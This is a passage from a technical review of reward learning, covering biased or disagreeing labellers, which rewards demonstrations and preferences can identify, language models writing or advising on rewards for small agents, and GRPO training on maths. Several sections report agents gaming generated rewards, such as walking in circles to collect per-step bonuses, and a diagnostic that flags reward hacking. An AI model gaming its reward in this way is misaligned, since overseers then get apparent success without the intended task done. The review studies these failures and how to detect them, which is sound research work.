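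The blend was also fairly robust to additional random errors. When another 30% of the answers were reversed, it kept 88% of its score, while the single model kept 74%. But the blend's weights depend on the clip, not the judge, so if two people give opposite answers about the same pair, it makes one prediction for both. It can learn that balance matters more in some situations and speed in others, but it can't determine whose criterion the robot should follow.

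### What labellers believe about the agent

Labellers may also disagree because they have different beliefs about how well the agent will perform. Suppose one clip shows a car taking a short road along a cliff and another shows it taking a longer, safer road. The short road is better if the car will always drive perfectly, and worse if it sometimes swerves. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) tested whether such beliefs affect people's answers.

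Volunteers compared 15 pairs of videos of a simulated self-driving car. Each pair showed the same route, driven legally, once quickly and once more cautiously. Beforehand, one group had watched the car drive well, another had watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a third had watched neither. After attention checks, 46 people remained in each group. Those who had seen the crashes favoured cautious driving more than those who had seen good driving (p = 0.015), but the effect was small. If one person is picked at random from each of these two groups, the one who saw the crashes is 31 percentage points more likely than the other to be the more cautious. Neither group differed significantly from the people who had seen no video beforehand. The analysis included only answers given with extreme confidence.

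In a separate grid experiment with simulated labellers, Dandekar and colleagues measured how much harm results when a labeller is wrong about how well the agent can follow a route. The grid has a goal and cliff squares, and the agent sometimes moves at random, whatever it has learned. The labeller judges each route by how well she thinks the agent can follow it.

| Share of random moves | Average return if the labeller expects none | Average return if she knows the true share |
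|---|---|---|
| 0% | 7.92 | 7.92 |
| 10% | 3.11 | 1.47 |
| 30% | −4.07 | −3.70 |
| 50% | −8.45 | −7.36 |

When the agent sometimes moved at random, it usually did better if the labeller had an accurate belief about how often this happened, because an optimistic labeller sends the agent too close to the cliff. The exception was at 10% random moves, where the optimistic labeller did better than the accurate one. Too much pessimism also hurt: when the agent made no random moves but the labeller expected 50%, the return fell from 7.92 to 3.47.

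Dandekar and colleagues recommend showing labellers a representative sample of the agent's current behaviour before they answer. If a company instead shows all its labellers the same flattering video, their answers may shift in the same direction, and comparing one labeller with another won't reveal the shift.

### When every teacher shares the bias

If every labeller in Pong treats a hit as if it were worth two points, their answers will be the same as those of unbiased labellers in a game where a hit does earn two points. No method that uses only the answers can distinguish the two cases. A filter flags nothing, and trust values rise for every labeller. The same would happen if all users of a chatbot preferred flattery.

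A designer who suspects what the labellers are biased about can still recover part of the true reward. When two clips contain the same number of hits, the extra points cancel and the labellers rank the clips by the real score. The designer can learn from these comparisons what a point is worth relative to other things, but has to find out what a hit is worth in some other way.

Changing the question can also reveal a bias. The short-sighted teacher preferred a reward of 2 at the end of a clip to a reward of 3 at the start. If the experimenter cuts both clips so that they end with the reward, the teacher prefers the 3. Even someone who doesn't know the true reward can tell from this reversal that the teacher's answers depend on where the clips end, provided nothing else in the clips matters. Similarly, a second camera would have shown that the robot claw only appeared to grasp its object.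 Giving different information to randomly chosen groups of labellers, as Dandekar and colleagues did, shows whether the labellers' beliefs affect their answers, but not which group is right.

The designer needs evidence from outside the same group of labellers to find out which answers are right, such as the final score, a sensor that detects whether the object has left the table, or an inspection of the finished work. How much evidence she needs depends on the error. If most experts give reversed answers, she only has to decide whether to reverse the learned reward, and a few comparisons with known answers can be enough for that. Hosseini and colleagues leave such outside checks to future work.

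To detect a bias about one feature, the designer has to check comparisons that test that feature. Suppose the designer verifies 20 comparisons in which one clip has more hits and the other has more points, and finds that the labellers got at least half of them wrong. If the labellers made only random mistakes, at a rate of 10%, the chance of this would be about one in 140,000. But if such pairs make up only 5% of all questions, a random sample of 20 will contain about one of them, and the bias will look like a random mistake.

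## What demonstrations and preferences reveal about the reward

Even an unbiased teacher who answers unlimited questions may leave the reward partly unknown. For example, someone who always takes the stairs may dislike lifts slightly or intensely, and watching her for longer won't show which. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) worked out which rewards still fit the data when a learner has an unlimited amount of one kind.

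Whether the remaining ambiguity matters depends on what the reward is for. They describe the data source as a function f from rewards to data, and the use as a function g from rewards to results, such as the best policy. Let R* be the true reward and R′ any reward the learner might settle on. The data are sufficient if

f(R′) = f(R*) implies g(R′) = g(R*)

In words, every reward that fits the data must give the same result when it is put to use.

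### Three rewards for one robot

Suppose a robot starts in a hall. It can leave, which ends the task, or enter a storeroom. In the storeroom it can pick up a parcel or give up, and either choice ends the task. The discount factor is 0.9. The table lists three possible rewards and what an observer would see under each.

| | Reward A | Reward B | Reward C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
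| Entering the storeroom | 0 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Picking up the parcel | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Giving up | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Perfect expert | Fetches the parcel | Fetches the parcel | Fetches the parcel |
| Noisy expert enters the storeroom | 60% | 52% | 60% |
| Noisy expert in the storeroom picks up the parcel | 73% | 73% | 73% |
| Noisy judge prefers the whole parcel route to leaving | 60% | 52% | 60% |
| Noisy judge prefers a clip of picking up to a clip of entering | 73% | 73% | 29% |

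The noisy expert chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(βQ), where Q is the action's optimal value and β, here 1, sets how reliable she is. The noisy judge follows the Bradley-Terry formula with the same β.

A perfect expert behaves identically under all three rewards. A noisy expert behaves differently under A and B, because she makes more mistakes when the options are closer in value. But she behaves identically under A and C, since C is A plus a shaping reward with a potential of 1 in the storeroom and 0 elsewhere. Comparing whole routes from the hall doesn't distinguish A from C either; only comparing single moves does.

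### What each kind of data leaves open

Skalse and colleagues proved general versions of these results. Perfect behaviour fixes the reward only up to changes that keep the same actions optimal in every state. A reward R′ passes this test if there is a function Ψ over states such that the average of

R′(s, a, s′) + γΨ(s′)

equals Ψ(s) for every optimal action a and is lower for every other action. Ψ is simply the optimal value of each state under the new reward. The result assumes that the expert sometimes takes every optimal action, so that an observer can treat the actions she never takes as worse. Without this assumption, a reward of zero everywhere would fit any behaviour, because it makes all actions equally good.

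Noisily rational behaviour determines the reward up to potential shaping and a change called redistribution over successor states. When an action has several possible outcomes, the expert's behaviour depends only on the average reward across them. If an action leads to either of two states with equal probability, rewards of 1 and 1 produce the same behaviour as rewards of 2 and 0.

Noisy comparisons of whole trajectories rule out redistribution, because the judge sees which outcome occurred. They still allow potential shaping if all starting states have the same potential. Shaping changes a trajectory's total reward by an amount that depends only on its starting state, so comparisons between trajectories from different starting states would reveal any difference in their potentials. Rewards for moves the agent can never make also remain unknown.

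Noisy comparisons of fragments fix the reward of every possible transition. If the judge compares a clip of a single move with an empty clip and prefers the move with probability P, its reward is

R(s, a, s′) = (1/β) log(P / (1 − P))

Under reward A, she prefers leaving to the empty clip 62.2% of the time, and log(0.622 / 0.378) gives back the 0.5.

Few experiments have people compare a clip with nothing. Comparisons between clips of equal length, like those of Christiano and colleagues, cannot reveal a constant added to the reward for every move, and in a task that ends, this constant can change which policy is best. If the constant in reward A is −0.5, leaving earns 0 and fetching the parcel earns −0.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 = −0.05, so the robot should leave. In a task that never ends, the constant would not affect which policy is best because every policy would collect the same extra amount.

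### What a judge's mistakes reveal

A judge who never errs reveals less about the reward than one who makes mistakes of the right kind. The perfect judge gives the same answer under A and B for every pair of clips in this task. For example, she ranks fetching the parcel above leaving, and leaving above giving up, under both.

This can matter even if the robot stays in the same environment. Suppose the storeroom contains a parcel only 70% of the time, and the robot otherwise has to give up. Entering is then worth 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63, so the robot should enter under reward A and leave under reward B. A perfect demonstration would show the robot which choice is right, because the expert would make that choice herself, but perfect comparisons would not. In other tasks perfect comparisons reveal more, and Skalse and colleagues give an example in which comparisons determine everything about the reward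 except its scale.

The noisy judge's error rate contains the missing information, but only if the learner knows how errors depend on the difference in value. Suppose instead that she gets 10% of answers wrong however clear the difference, like the mistaken teacher in B-Pref. She then prefers the parcel route to leaving 90% of the time under both A and B. A learner that assumes the Bradley-Terry formula will still infer sizes for the differences. Because all three pairs of routes show the same 90% majority, its best fit puts leaving halfway between giving up and fetching the parcel. The robot would therefore enter the storeroom when the chance of a parcel is 70%, which is a mistake if the true reward is B.

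### When the environment changes

Most of this ambiguity is harmless when the goal is to find the best policy in the same environment. Skalse and colleagues show that perfect demonstrations, noisily rational demonstrations and both kinds of noisy comparison are each enough to find that policy. Demonstrations become much less reliable when the learned reward is used in a different environment.

Suppose that when a robot pushes a cart, the cart reaches a loading bay 90% of the time and falls down the stairs 10% of the time. The true reward is 1 for the bay and −4 for the stairs, so pushing earns 0.5 on average, while waiting earns 0. A reward of 0 for the bay and 5 for the stairs gives pushing the same average, so even a noisy expert would behave identically under both. If the floor becomes slippery and the cart falls half the time, pushing earns an average of −1.5 under the true reward but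 2.5 under the other, so a robot that had learned the wrong reward would keep pushing when it should wait.

Even a small change in the environment can have this effect. Rewards of −99.5 for the bay and 900.5 for the stairs also average 0.5. If the chance of a fall rises from 10% to 11%, the value of pushing under these rewards rises to 10.5, while its true value falls to 0.45. Skalse and colleagues proved that wherever the dynamics change, redistribution can give an action any average reward. This is a worst case, and a learner that favours small rewards would not choose such numbers. But any success would then be due to that preference, since the demonstrations fit both sets of rewards.

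Noisy comparisons avoid this problem if the new environment only changes how likely the outcomes are, because a judge can compare a cart in the bay with a cart at the bottom of the stairs. The rewards for outcomes that were impossible during training remain unknown.

Designers often define the reward as a function of the state and action alone, which rules out redistribution. But in the example, this would combine the bay and the stairs into a single reward of 0.5 for pushing, which would be wrong once the floor became slippery.

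Changing the discount factor can also expose the ambiguity. With a discount factor of 0.4, the robot should leave under reward A, because the parcel is worth only 0.4 from the hall. Under reward C it should still enter, because it receives the 0.9 immediately. Reward C was equivalent to A only for a discount factor of 0.9.

Another remedy is to teach in several environments. Larian and colleagues generated 50 small grids with the same reward but different layouts, kept ten for testing, and had a simulated teacher who knew the reward choose where and what to teach. The learned reward led to optimal behaviour in the test grids with every kind of feedback they tried, but not when the same number of questions was spread at random. The teacher needed only four or five grids on average when it used demonstrations. A human teacher would have to know a great deal about both the reward and the environments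 to choose this well.

### Experts who do not fit the model

All these results assume that the learner knows how the expert's behaviour depends on the reward. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) drop this assumption for demonstrations. They use one function to describe how the expert behaves and another to describe how the learner thinks she behaves, then ask how far the learned reward can be from the true one.

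A learner that assumes the expert is perfect cannot treat any of the expert's actions as mistakes. If the noisy expert enters the storeroom 60% of the time and leaves 40% of the time, the learner concludes that the two actions are equally good, although under reward A they are worth 0.9 and 0.5.

Assuming a noisily rational expert is safer. The learner will still find the best policy if the expert takes every action at least occasionally and the best action most often, whatever the exact probabilities. An expert who would rather have the parcel but usually leaves from habit breaks this condition, and the learner will conclude that she prefers leaving. If the learned reward must also rank all the other policies correctly, the learner can be wrong only about the expert's β. For example, a learner that assumes β = 1 when the expert's β is 2 will infer rewards twice as large as they should be.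 The doubling is harmless if the agent has no other reward, but it could change the best policy if the designer adds the learned reward to a task reward.

The learner also needs to know how the expert discounts the future. Suppose entering the storeroom gives a reward of −90, collecting the parcel on the next step gives 101, and leaving instead of entering gives 0.5. An expert with a discount factor of 0.9 values entering at −90 + 90.9 = 0.9, so she enters. A learner that assumes a discount factor of 0.89 calculates the value as −0.11 and predicts that she will leave, so when she enters, it rules out the true reward. Skalse and Abate measure the difference between two rewards on a scale from 0, where they rank all policies identically, to 1, where they are opposites. They show that any error in the discount factor or the assumed dynamics, however small, can put the learned reward about 0.5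 away from the true one. Real experts probably don't fit the usual model of a constant discount factor, since there is extensive evidence that people discount the near future more steeply than the distant future.

They also found that tiny errors in the observed behaviour can reverse the inferred preference. If one action is better than another by only 0.001, a noisy expert with β = 1 picks it 50.025% of the time, so a modest sample could easily suggest that the other action is better. However, their proof relies on rewards this close to zero, which they consider unlikely in practice.

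These results show how large the errors can be, but not how often large errors occur. Skalse and Abate cite a 2021 experimental study by Chan and colleagues in which inaccurate models of the expert caused large errors and more accurate models reduced them.

### Every kind of guidance as a choice

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, proposed a single model for demonstrations, advice and preferences. It treats each as a choice c from a set of options C, and the person is more likely to choose an option that stands for better behaviour:

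P(c) = exp(β r(ψ(c))) / Σ exp(β r(ψ(c′)))

The sum is over all options c′ in C. The function ψ maps an option to robot behaviour, and r is the total reward of that behaviour.

| Guidance | Options | Behaviour each option stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | The two clips | The clip itself |
| Demonstration | Every route the person could have shown | The route itself |
| Instruction | Every instruction the person might have given | Any route that obeys it |
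| Praise or punishment | Praise, punishment | Praise: what the robot did. Punishment: what the person expected it to do |
| Off switch | Switch off, do nothing | Switch off: stop here. Do nothing: carry on |

A robot can better interpret what a person meant by considering the other options she had. A robot that stands still obeys the instruction "Do not go into the water", but a person who wanted it to stand still would probably have said so. Defining punishment by what the person expected fits MacGlashan and colleagues' finding that people judge an agent against its earlier behaviour.

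The robot can't observe which options the expert considered, so it may get them wrong. If the storeroom is locked, the expert's only option is to leave the hall, and leaving shows nothing about whether she wants the parcel. A robot that believes the storeroom was open will take her leaving as evidence that she doesn't want the parcel.

Jeon and colleagues combine several kinds of guidance by multiplying the probabilities for each kind, with a separate β for each. Like Griffith and colleagues' method, this counts repeated mistakes as independent evidence. It also makes errors in β more serious, because if the learner overestimates the reliability of only the demonstrations, they will outweigh the comparisons whenever the two disagree.

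They also let the robot choose which kind of guidance to request, based on how much it expected to learn about the reward from each. Demonstrations were best at the start and comparisons were best later, the same order Ibarz and colleagues had chosen for Atari.

### Training on six kinds of feedback

Metz and colleagues tested six kinds of simulated feedback in ten environments, including walking robots and driving on a motorway. The six kinds were ratings, comparisons, demonstrations, corrections, descriptions (scores for groups of similar states and actions), and comparisons between two such groups. They used 10,000 examples of each kind and trained agents on the resulting rewards with five random seeds.

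The two kinds of feedback based on descriptions generally produced the best agents, although demonstrations did best for a swimming robot. Other kinds of feedback matched or beat ordinary comparisons across the environments. But 10,000 demonstrations would take a person far more work than 10,000 comparisons, and the simulated descriptions used averages of the true reward that a person would find hard to estimate. The experiment therefore compares how informative each kind of feedback is when it is plentiful, without showing which makes the best use of a person's time.

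Rewards learned from demonstrations and corrections matched the true reward less closely than the other learned rewards did, but some of them trained good agents, including a humanoid robot that performed nearly as well as an expert. For a four-legged robot, learned rewards that closely matched the true one produced mediocre agents. One possible explanation from the theory is that correlation is a poor measure of whether two rewards have the same best policy. In the parcel example, rewards A and C rank all policies identically, although their correlation over the four moves is 0.08. Rewards A and B have a correlation of 0.96, but their best actions differ when the storeroom is sometimes empty.

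Metz and colleagues averaged the rewards learned from all six kinds of feedback. The averaged reward worked as well as the best single kind for a running robot, but no better than the average single kind for a two-legged walker. Early tests suggested that a well-chosen subset would work better than all six.

Which feedback works best also depends on how informative the questions are. When Larian and colleagues chose a limited number of questions at random in grids with lava, emergency stops worked better than comparisons. The stops came just before the agent stepped into lava, which was the most important thing to learn about, while the comparisons used pairs of random routes that rarely differed in whether they touched lava.

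## Language models as advisers in tasks with rare rewards

A language model can give every kind of guidance covered so far, and much more cheaply than a person can. In the systems below, it advises a separate, much smaller agent that learns by trial and error. The advice takes four main forms.

| Form | Example | Can a wrong answer change the best policy? |
|---|---|---|
| Reward code | A program that pays 0.2 for picking up a key | Yes |
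| Score for each state, used as a potential | 0.8 for standing near the door | No, if the theorem's conditions hold |
| Recommended action | "Turn left" | No, because the reward stays the same |
| Preference between images or clips | The drawer is more open in the second image | Yes if the learned reward is added directly, no if it serves as a potential |

Müller and Kudenko summarise a 2025 comparison by Klissarov and colleagues, in which reward models learned from a language model's preferences worked best. Reward code written by the language model fitted the task better than measures of how closely an image matches a written goal, but it needs a symbolic description of the environment. When asked for a numerical reward at each step, the language model missed important details in complex environments.

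### Rewards written as code

In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) treat a generated reward as a program to debug. Most of their tasks come from MiniGrid, a collection of small grid worlds in which the agent sees only nearby squares and earns a reward only for finishing. In DoorKey-8×8, for example, it has to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. They gave a small language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, a description of each task, and it wrote a Python function that adds bonuses to the task reward. The function can store information during an episode, so it can avoid giving the same bonus twice. They then used PPO to train an agent on the total reward for 3,000 episodes.

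The worst functions gave a small bonus at every step, a problem Wang and colleagues call reward flooding. One function for DoorKey-8×8 gave 0.02 for each step forward. With their discount factor of 0.99, walking forward forever would yield a discounted total of 0.02 / (1 − 0.99) = 2, while reaching the goal yields at most 1. The agent learned to walk in circles, like the simulated bicycle, and finished the task only about 5% of the time. Other functions contained errors about the environment's interface, such as using the number for "turn left" as a direction of travel. In a few cases the bonuses were too small to help.

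Wang and colleagues repair a function by first training an agent on it for 500 episodes. If the average total reward is above 0.5 but the agent succeeds less than 20% of the time, a program warns of reward hacking. If the average reward and the success rate are both below 0.1, it warns that the bonuses may be too weak. The language model then receives its old code, the results, any warnings and a fixed list of common mistakes, and rewrites the function. After at most three revisions, a new agent trains on the final version from scratch.

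In one DoorKey-8×8 run, the first reward function gave the agent one-time rewards of 0.2 for the key and 0.25 for the door, plus 0.01 for every step it held the key. The agent succeeded 29% of the time in the short trial. The first revision replaced the reward for holding the key with one for moving farther right than before, which raised success to 67%. The second raised the one-time rewards to 0.5 and added more rewards for exploring, and success rose to 78%. The last revision dropped the exploration rewards and penalized the agent for standing still too long. The final agent succeeded 99% of the time, though it trained six times as long as the trial agents.

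The table shows average success rates over ten runs.

| Task | No bonuses | First function | After repair | Human-written bonuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey-8×8 | 2.3% | 58.3% | 97.6% | 100% |
| KeyCorridor | 11.7% | 31.2% | 86.7% | 29.2% |
| UnlockPickup | 0.1% | 15.8% | 24.3% | 18.9% |
| ObstructedMaze | 0.5% | 7.4% | 6.6% | 6.5% |
| LavaGap | 64.4% | 38.2% | 54.4% | 63.1% |
| FourRooms | 27.2% | 19.9% | 23.3% | 17.7% |

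In LavaGap and FourRooms, the averages were highest without any bonuses. The generated functions don't have to be differences in potential, so they can change which policy is best, even after repair. For example, a one-time bonus of 0.5 for a key the agent doesn't need could make a detour to fetch it worthwhile.

### How much the repair contributes

Longer training explains little of the improvement. When agents in DoorKey-8×8 trained for as many episodes as the whole repair process used, they succeeded 4.7% of the time without bonuses and 57.9% with the first function. Wang and colleagues varied what the language model received before each revision and found that the list of common mistakes mattered much more than longer training.

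| Information for the revision | DoorKey-8×8 | KeyCorridor |
|---|---|---|
| Results only | 68.6% | 11.5% |
| Results and the list of mistakes | 87.6% | 70.7% |
| Results, the list and specific warnings | 97.6% | 86.7% |

Ten runs were too few to establish a gain from the warnings. The list doesn't depend on the results, so a designer can provide it from the start. Wang and colleagues then did this and also described the interface fully. None of the functions they tested under these conditions misread the interface, and repair had less to fix.

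| Language model | Task | First function | After repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | DoorKey-8×8 | 79.2% | 94.6% |
| Haiku 4.5 | KeyCorridor | 52.1% | 46.5% |
| Opus 5 | DoorKey-8×8 | 91.1% | 99.9% |
| Opus 5 | KeyCorridor | 84.2% | 99.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DoorKey-8×8 | 99.5% | 99.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | KeyCorridor | 62.7% | 77.9% |

Five of the six averages rose, but none of the differences was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. A simple search did about as well as diagnosis. In this search, Haiku wrote two functions, revised the better one twice using only the results, and kept the best of the four. Agents then succeeded 98.4% of the time in DoorKey-8×8 and 61.7% in KeyCorridor.

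Search works well in DoorKey-8×8 because the functions differ widely in quality. When Wang and colleagues trained agents on every combination of five functions and five random seeds, the choice of function accounted for an estimated 96% of the variation in success. Discarding a bad function therefore helps far more than retraining with a different seed.

The diagnosis can also do harm. An agent that has learned to fetch the key and open the door, but not yet to reach the goal, collects a lot of reward without succeeding, so it can trigger the warning about reward hacking. In a small test with three runs per setting, removing that warning raised success in KeyCorridor from 71% to 100%. On simulated running and hopping robots, which have no yes-or-no measure of success, the warning appeared at every check and led the model to remove useful parts of the reward. The repair process depends on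 a record of success separate from the bonuses, because the agent walking in circles would have looked excellent if judged by total reward alone.

### Judgements turned into potentials

Two other systems from 2026 are meant to prevent these failures by using the model's judgement as a potential. One is Müller and Kudenko's method for robot arms, which learns a potential from a vision language model's preferences between images. To measure how accurate those preferences were, Müller and Kudenko took 100 images from each of seven tasks and had small models, with 8 and 16 billion parameters, compare every pair in both orders. Accuracy ranged from 48% for opening a drawer to 75% for opening a microwave. Always choosing the second image would score 49.5%.

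The larger model chose the second image in 81% to 94% of comparisons, depending on the task. This systematic bias largely cancels because training randomizes the order of the images. For example, a model might judge 20% of pairs correctly and pick the second image in all the others. The better image is second half the time, so the model picks it in 20% + 40% = 60% of comparisons, and collecting more comparisons makes the correct ranking clearer. Random ordering would not cancel a preference for something visible in the image, such as a gripper close to the camera.

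In the two tasks where accuracy was no better than chance, agents still learned slightly faster than with the sparse reward alone. A potential also limits the damage from rewards for things that haven't happened, because the agent loses the mistaken bonus when it leaves the state. *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards* (2024) found that when vision language models supply the reward directly, such rewards hurt training more than missing rewards do.

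Hounwanou, Eze and Gaba (2026), in *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback*, use a text-only language model instead. The model divides the task into subgoals, such as "pick up the key", and scores each state from 0 to 1 for progress towards the current subgoal. They use this score as the potential in reward shaping, and argue that the best policies stay the same however wrong the scores are.

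Hounwanou and colleagues' experiments don't show whether the scores speed up learning. In a pilot on DoorKey-6×6, an ordinary PPO agent succeeded 28.1% of the time and an agent that received subgoals 9.3%, but the researchers had switched the shaping off because scoring every step with a language model on their processor would have taken weeks. The pilot was also small, with three runs per agent and about 6% of the training that PPO usually needs for this task.

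The pilot exposed a problem with the plans. In all three runs, the agent never got past its first subgoal. The language model, Qwen-2.5 from 2024, wrote subgoals like "Turn left to face east again", which the program that checks for completed subgoals did not recognise. In a separate test on 20 tasks, the model's plans averaged eight subgoals, while human-written plans averaged about 3.6. The model's plans covered 55% of the human-written subgoals and added about five others per plan.

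The extra subgoals matter because the bonuses stop cancelling when the subgoal changes. Suppose the agent picks up the key, which raises its score for that subgoal to 1, and the same state scores only 0.2 for the next subgoal, "open the door". The next bonus is calculated from 0.2, so ignoring the discount, the agent keeps the difference of 0.8. It can earn a similar amount by completing a useless subgoal, so a detour may become the best policy. To fix this, the bonus for each move would have to use the new subgoal's score for the state the agent enters.

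Hounwanou and colleagues also checked their claim on a task with three states. The best policy stayed the same under all four potentials they tried, even though the theorem requires the final state's potential to be 0 and some of the four did not meet that condition. A potential of −3 in every state would have changed the best policy, because never finishing would then be worth 2 and finishing only 1.47. The language model's scores are never negative, but an episode that ends in failure with a high score would give the agent a bonus that is never subtracted.

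### A best policy the agent may never find

A potential that meets all the conditions can still keep the agent away from a rare reward. Hounwanou and colleagues acknowledge that bad scores can direct exploration away from useful areas, but they treat this as slower learning. The delay can easily exceed the training budget.

Suppose a language model gives a dead-end room a score of 0.9 and the corridor to the goal 0.1. By Wiewiora's equivalence, a Q-learning agent acts as if these were its starting estimates. As long as the agent finds no reward, each round of updates lowers the room's estimates by a fraction α(1 − γ). With a step size α of 0.1 and a discount factor γ of 0.99, that is 0.1%, so the estimates take about 2,200 rounds to fall from 0.9 to 0.1. If the room has 20 squares with four actions each, a round takes 80 moves, and the agent needs about 176,000 moves there before the corridor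 looks equally good. Random exploration may take it out sooner, but it then returns because the room's estimates are still higher.

Even a perfect potential can fail. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, used the optimal values as the potential on a 25×25 grid and varied the agent's initial estimates. Agents whose estimates started at 0 soon found the best route, while those whose estimates started at −1 or 1 had not settled on it after 100,000 steps.

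The five-by-five grid from the beginning of this report helps explain the failure at −1. With this kind of potential, bumping into the wall at the start earned about −0.05. If the agent does this first, its estimate for that move shifts towards −0.05 + 0.9 × (−1) = −0.95. The untried moves are still at −1, so the agent prefers bumping into the wall again. Müller and Kudenko propose compensating by adding a constant to the potential of every non-terminal state, although this can make ending an episode look too attractive or too unattractive.

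They also point out that a positive potential penalizes small improvements. With a discount factor of 0.99, a move that raises the potential from 0.800 to 0.805 earns 0.99 × 0.805 − 0.800, or about −0.003. This could easily affect a robot arm, since its surroundings change very little between steps.

The most direct experiment had more favourable results. Müller and Kudenko ran several door-opening tests, including the one in which every comparison was wrong, with 20 agents at each level of accuracy. Agents learned faster when at least 60% of the answers were correct. Even agents that received only wrong answers eventually overtook those with the sparse reward alone. Müller and Kudenko suggest that the potential made these agents explore more efficiently, though not towards the goal.

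However, agents in these tasks sometimes reach the goal by chance, and each agent began by exploring without guidance. Once an agent has found the reward, it can start to correct the potential's influence. The experiment therefore doesn't test a game like Montezuma's Revenge, where agents succeed by chance so rarely that a wrong potential could prevent them from succeeding throughout training.

### Recommended actions of varying quality

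Jain and Grossmann (2025), in *Guiding Exploration in Reinforcement Learning Through LLM-Augmented Observations*, give the agent a language model's suggested action as an extra input every five steps. The agent uses the task reward to learn when to follow the suggestion. They checked 30 suggestions by hand and found that 73% were optimal and 76% came from a correct reading of the map. Because the sample is small, the true share of optimal suggestions could be anywhere from about 56% to 86%.

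| Task | No suggestions | Language model | Perfect suggestions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to an object | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Go to a specified door | 74.2% | 75.0% | 96.4% |
| Pick up an object at a described location | 17.2% | 29.5% | 42.1% |

The language model's suggestions gave about half the benefit of perfect ones in the hardest task, but almost none in the door task. In the easiest task, they let agents reach a 50% success rate in about a ninth of the time. Less frequent suggestions helped much less, and in the hardest task, one every ten steps raised success only to 18.9%. Because the suggestion is part of the agent's input, the agent still relies on the language model after training, whereas a potential is needed only during training.

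Kadkol and Wong (2026) controlled the quality of the advice more closely in *Reinforcement Learning from LLM-Generated (Suboptimal) Demonstrations*. Claude Sonnet 5.5 wrote rules covering eight skills for UnlockPickup, a task in which the agent has to fetch a key, unlock a door, put the key down and pick up a box in the next room. Kadkol and Wong replaced one or two of these skills with random actions and used the resulting advice to train agents in two ways.

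The simpler method first trains the agent's value estimates on successful episodes of the advice, so the agent tends to copy the advised actions. The alternative, value warmstart, also uses failed episodes. It estimates how promising each situation is and gives every action there the same initial value. This is close to using those estimates as a potential, by Wiewiora's equivalence. With both methods, the agent also follows the advice directly on 25% of its moves at first, and on 2.5% after the first fifth of training.

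| Skill replaced with random actions | Return from following the advice alone | Agent trained with value warmstart |
|---|---|---|
| Picking up the key | 0.88 | About 0.9 within 500,000 steps |
| Unlocking the door | 0.88 | About 0.9 within 500,000 steps |
| Walking to the door | 0.56 | Similar, after a short delay |
| Walking to the box | 0.2 | Similar, but only near the end of training |

Agents without advice received almost no reward. An agent acting at random in front of a door soon unlocks it, but walking to the box takes a long run of correct moves. When both walks were random, the return levelled off at about 0.6. Agents that copied the actions started well, but their return fell to almost zero between 500,000 and a million steps. With one skill replaced, it recovered only to between 0.4 and 0.7 by the end of training, at two million steps.

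Random actions imitate an adviser that doesn't know what to do next, rather than one that consistently makes the same mistakes. Kadkol and Wong also wrote three sets of rules by hand to resemble the range of quality they had seen from language models. The worst set could try the door before fetching the key, and agents that copied it levelled off at a return of about 0.1 in UnlockPickup. With the two better sets, agents started at 0.3 to 0.4 and kept improving. Kadkol and Wong did not try value warmstart with these rules, so it is unclear how well that method handles consistent mistakes.

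Imperfect subgoals can do little harm. In a text-based crafting game, *SCOPE* (2025) compared a language model's subgoals, some of which were hard to interpret, with a clear sequence designed by people. The human-designed subgoals improved the success rate by only 2%.

### Invented objects and misplaced confidence

Language models can also base their advice on things that aren't there. *HEAL* (2025) tested 12 models as planners for agents in simulated environments. When the task conflicted with the scene, the models hallucinated up to 40 times as often as with ordinary prompts. The study examined the plans without training an agent on them, so the effect on a learner has to be inferred. A bonus for touching a nonexistent key is harmless because the agent can never collect it, but a subgoal to fetch that key could hold up the agent for a whole episode, as the unrecognised subgoals did in Hounwanou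 and colleagues' pilot.

A model's stated uncertainty could help the agent discount such advice, but only if the uncertainty is higher when the advice is wrong. *Guiding Reinforcement Learning Using Uncertainty-Aware Large Language Models* (2024) gives two examples in which a model advised an agent to walk into a wall. One model's uncertainty was only 23%. The other model, which the researchers had calibrated so that its uncertainty better reflected its errors, was 67% uncertain, above their threshold of 50%. An agent that weighted advice by confidence would have relied heavily on the first model's advice and much less on the second's.

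## Language models as learners: worked solutions, hints and ratings

The language models in the previous section advised other agents, but a language model can also be the agent that learns. Its state is the text so far, and its action is the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Most of the experiments below train small open models on maths problems with known answers. A program gives a reward of 1 if the model's final answer matches the known one and 0 otherwise, so a solution of several thousand tokens gets a single reward at the end. Many other tasks, such as advising someone on a personal problem, have no answer to check, so developers often use people's ratings as the reward.

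### When every attempt fails

GRPO (group relative policy optimization) is a standard method for problems whose answers can be checked. The model makes several attempts at a problem, often eight, and the advantage of each attempt is its reward minus the group's average. If two of the eight are correct, the average is 0.25, so the correct attempts get 0.75 and the wrong ones −0.25. Training then makes the tokens in correct attempts more likely and those in wrong attempts less likely. The original version also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which several of the methods below omit.

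If all eight attempts fail, every advantage is 0 − 0 = 0, and the model learns nothing from the problem. The same happens if all eight succeed. If the model solves a problem with probability p, the chance that a group of G attempts contains both successes and failures is

1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G

A model with a 1% success rate on a problem fails all eight attempts 92% of the time. If a hint raises the success rate to 30%, that falls to 6%. Problems this hard are common. In *POPE*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) gave a small model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, 32 attempts at each problem in a widely used maths set, and it solved fewer than half of the problems at least once.

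Qu and colleagues tried to encourage exploration by adding a bonus for less predictable output, but the text became more and more random and the model solved hardly any more of the hard problems. Mixing in easier problems made things worse, because training kept improving the model where it already succeeded. Scoring individual steps doesn't help either, according to *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025). These methods estimate a step's value by completing the solution from that step several times, so if no completion succeeds, every step gets the same score.

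### Copying a stronger model

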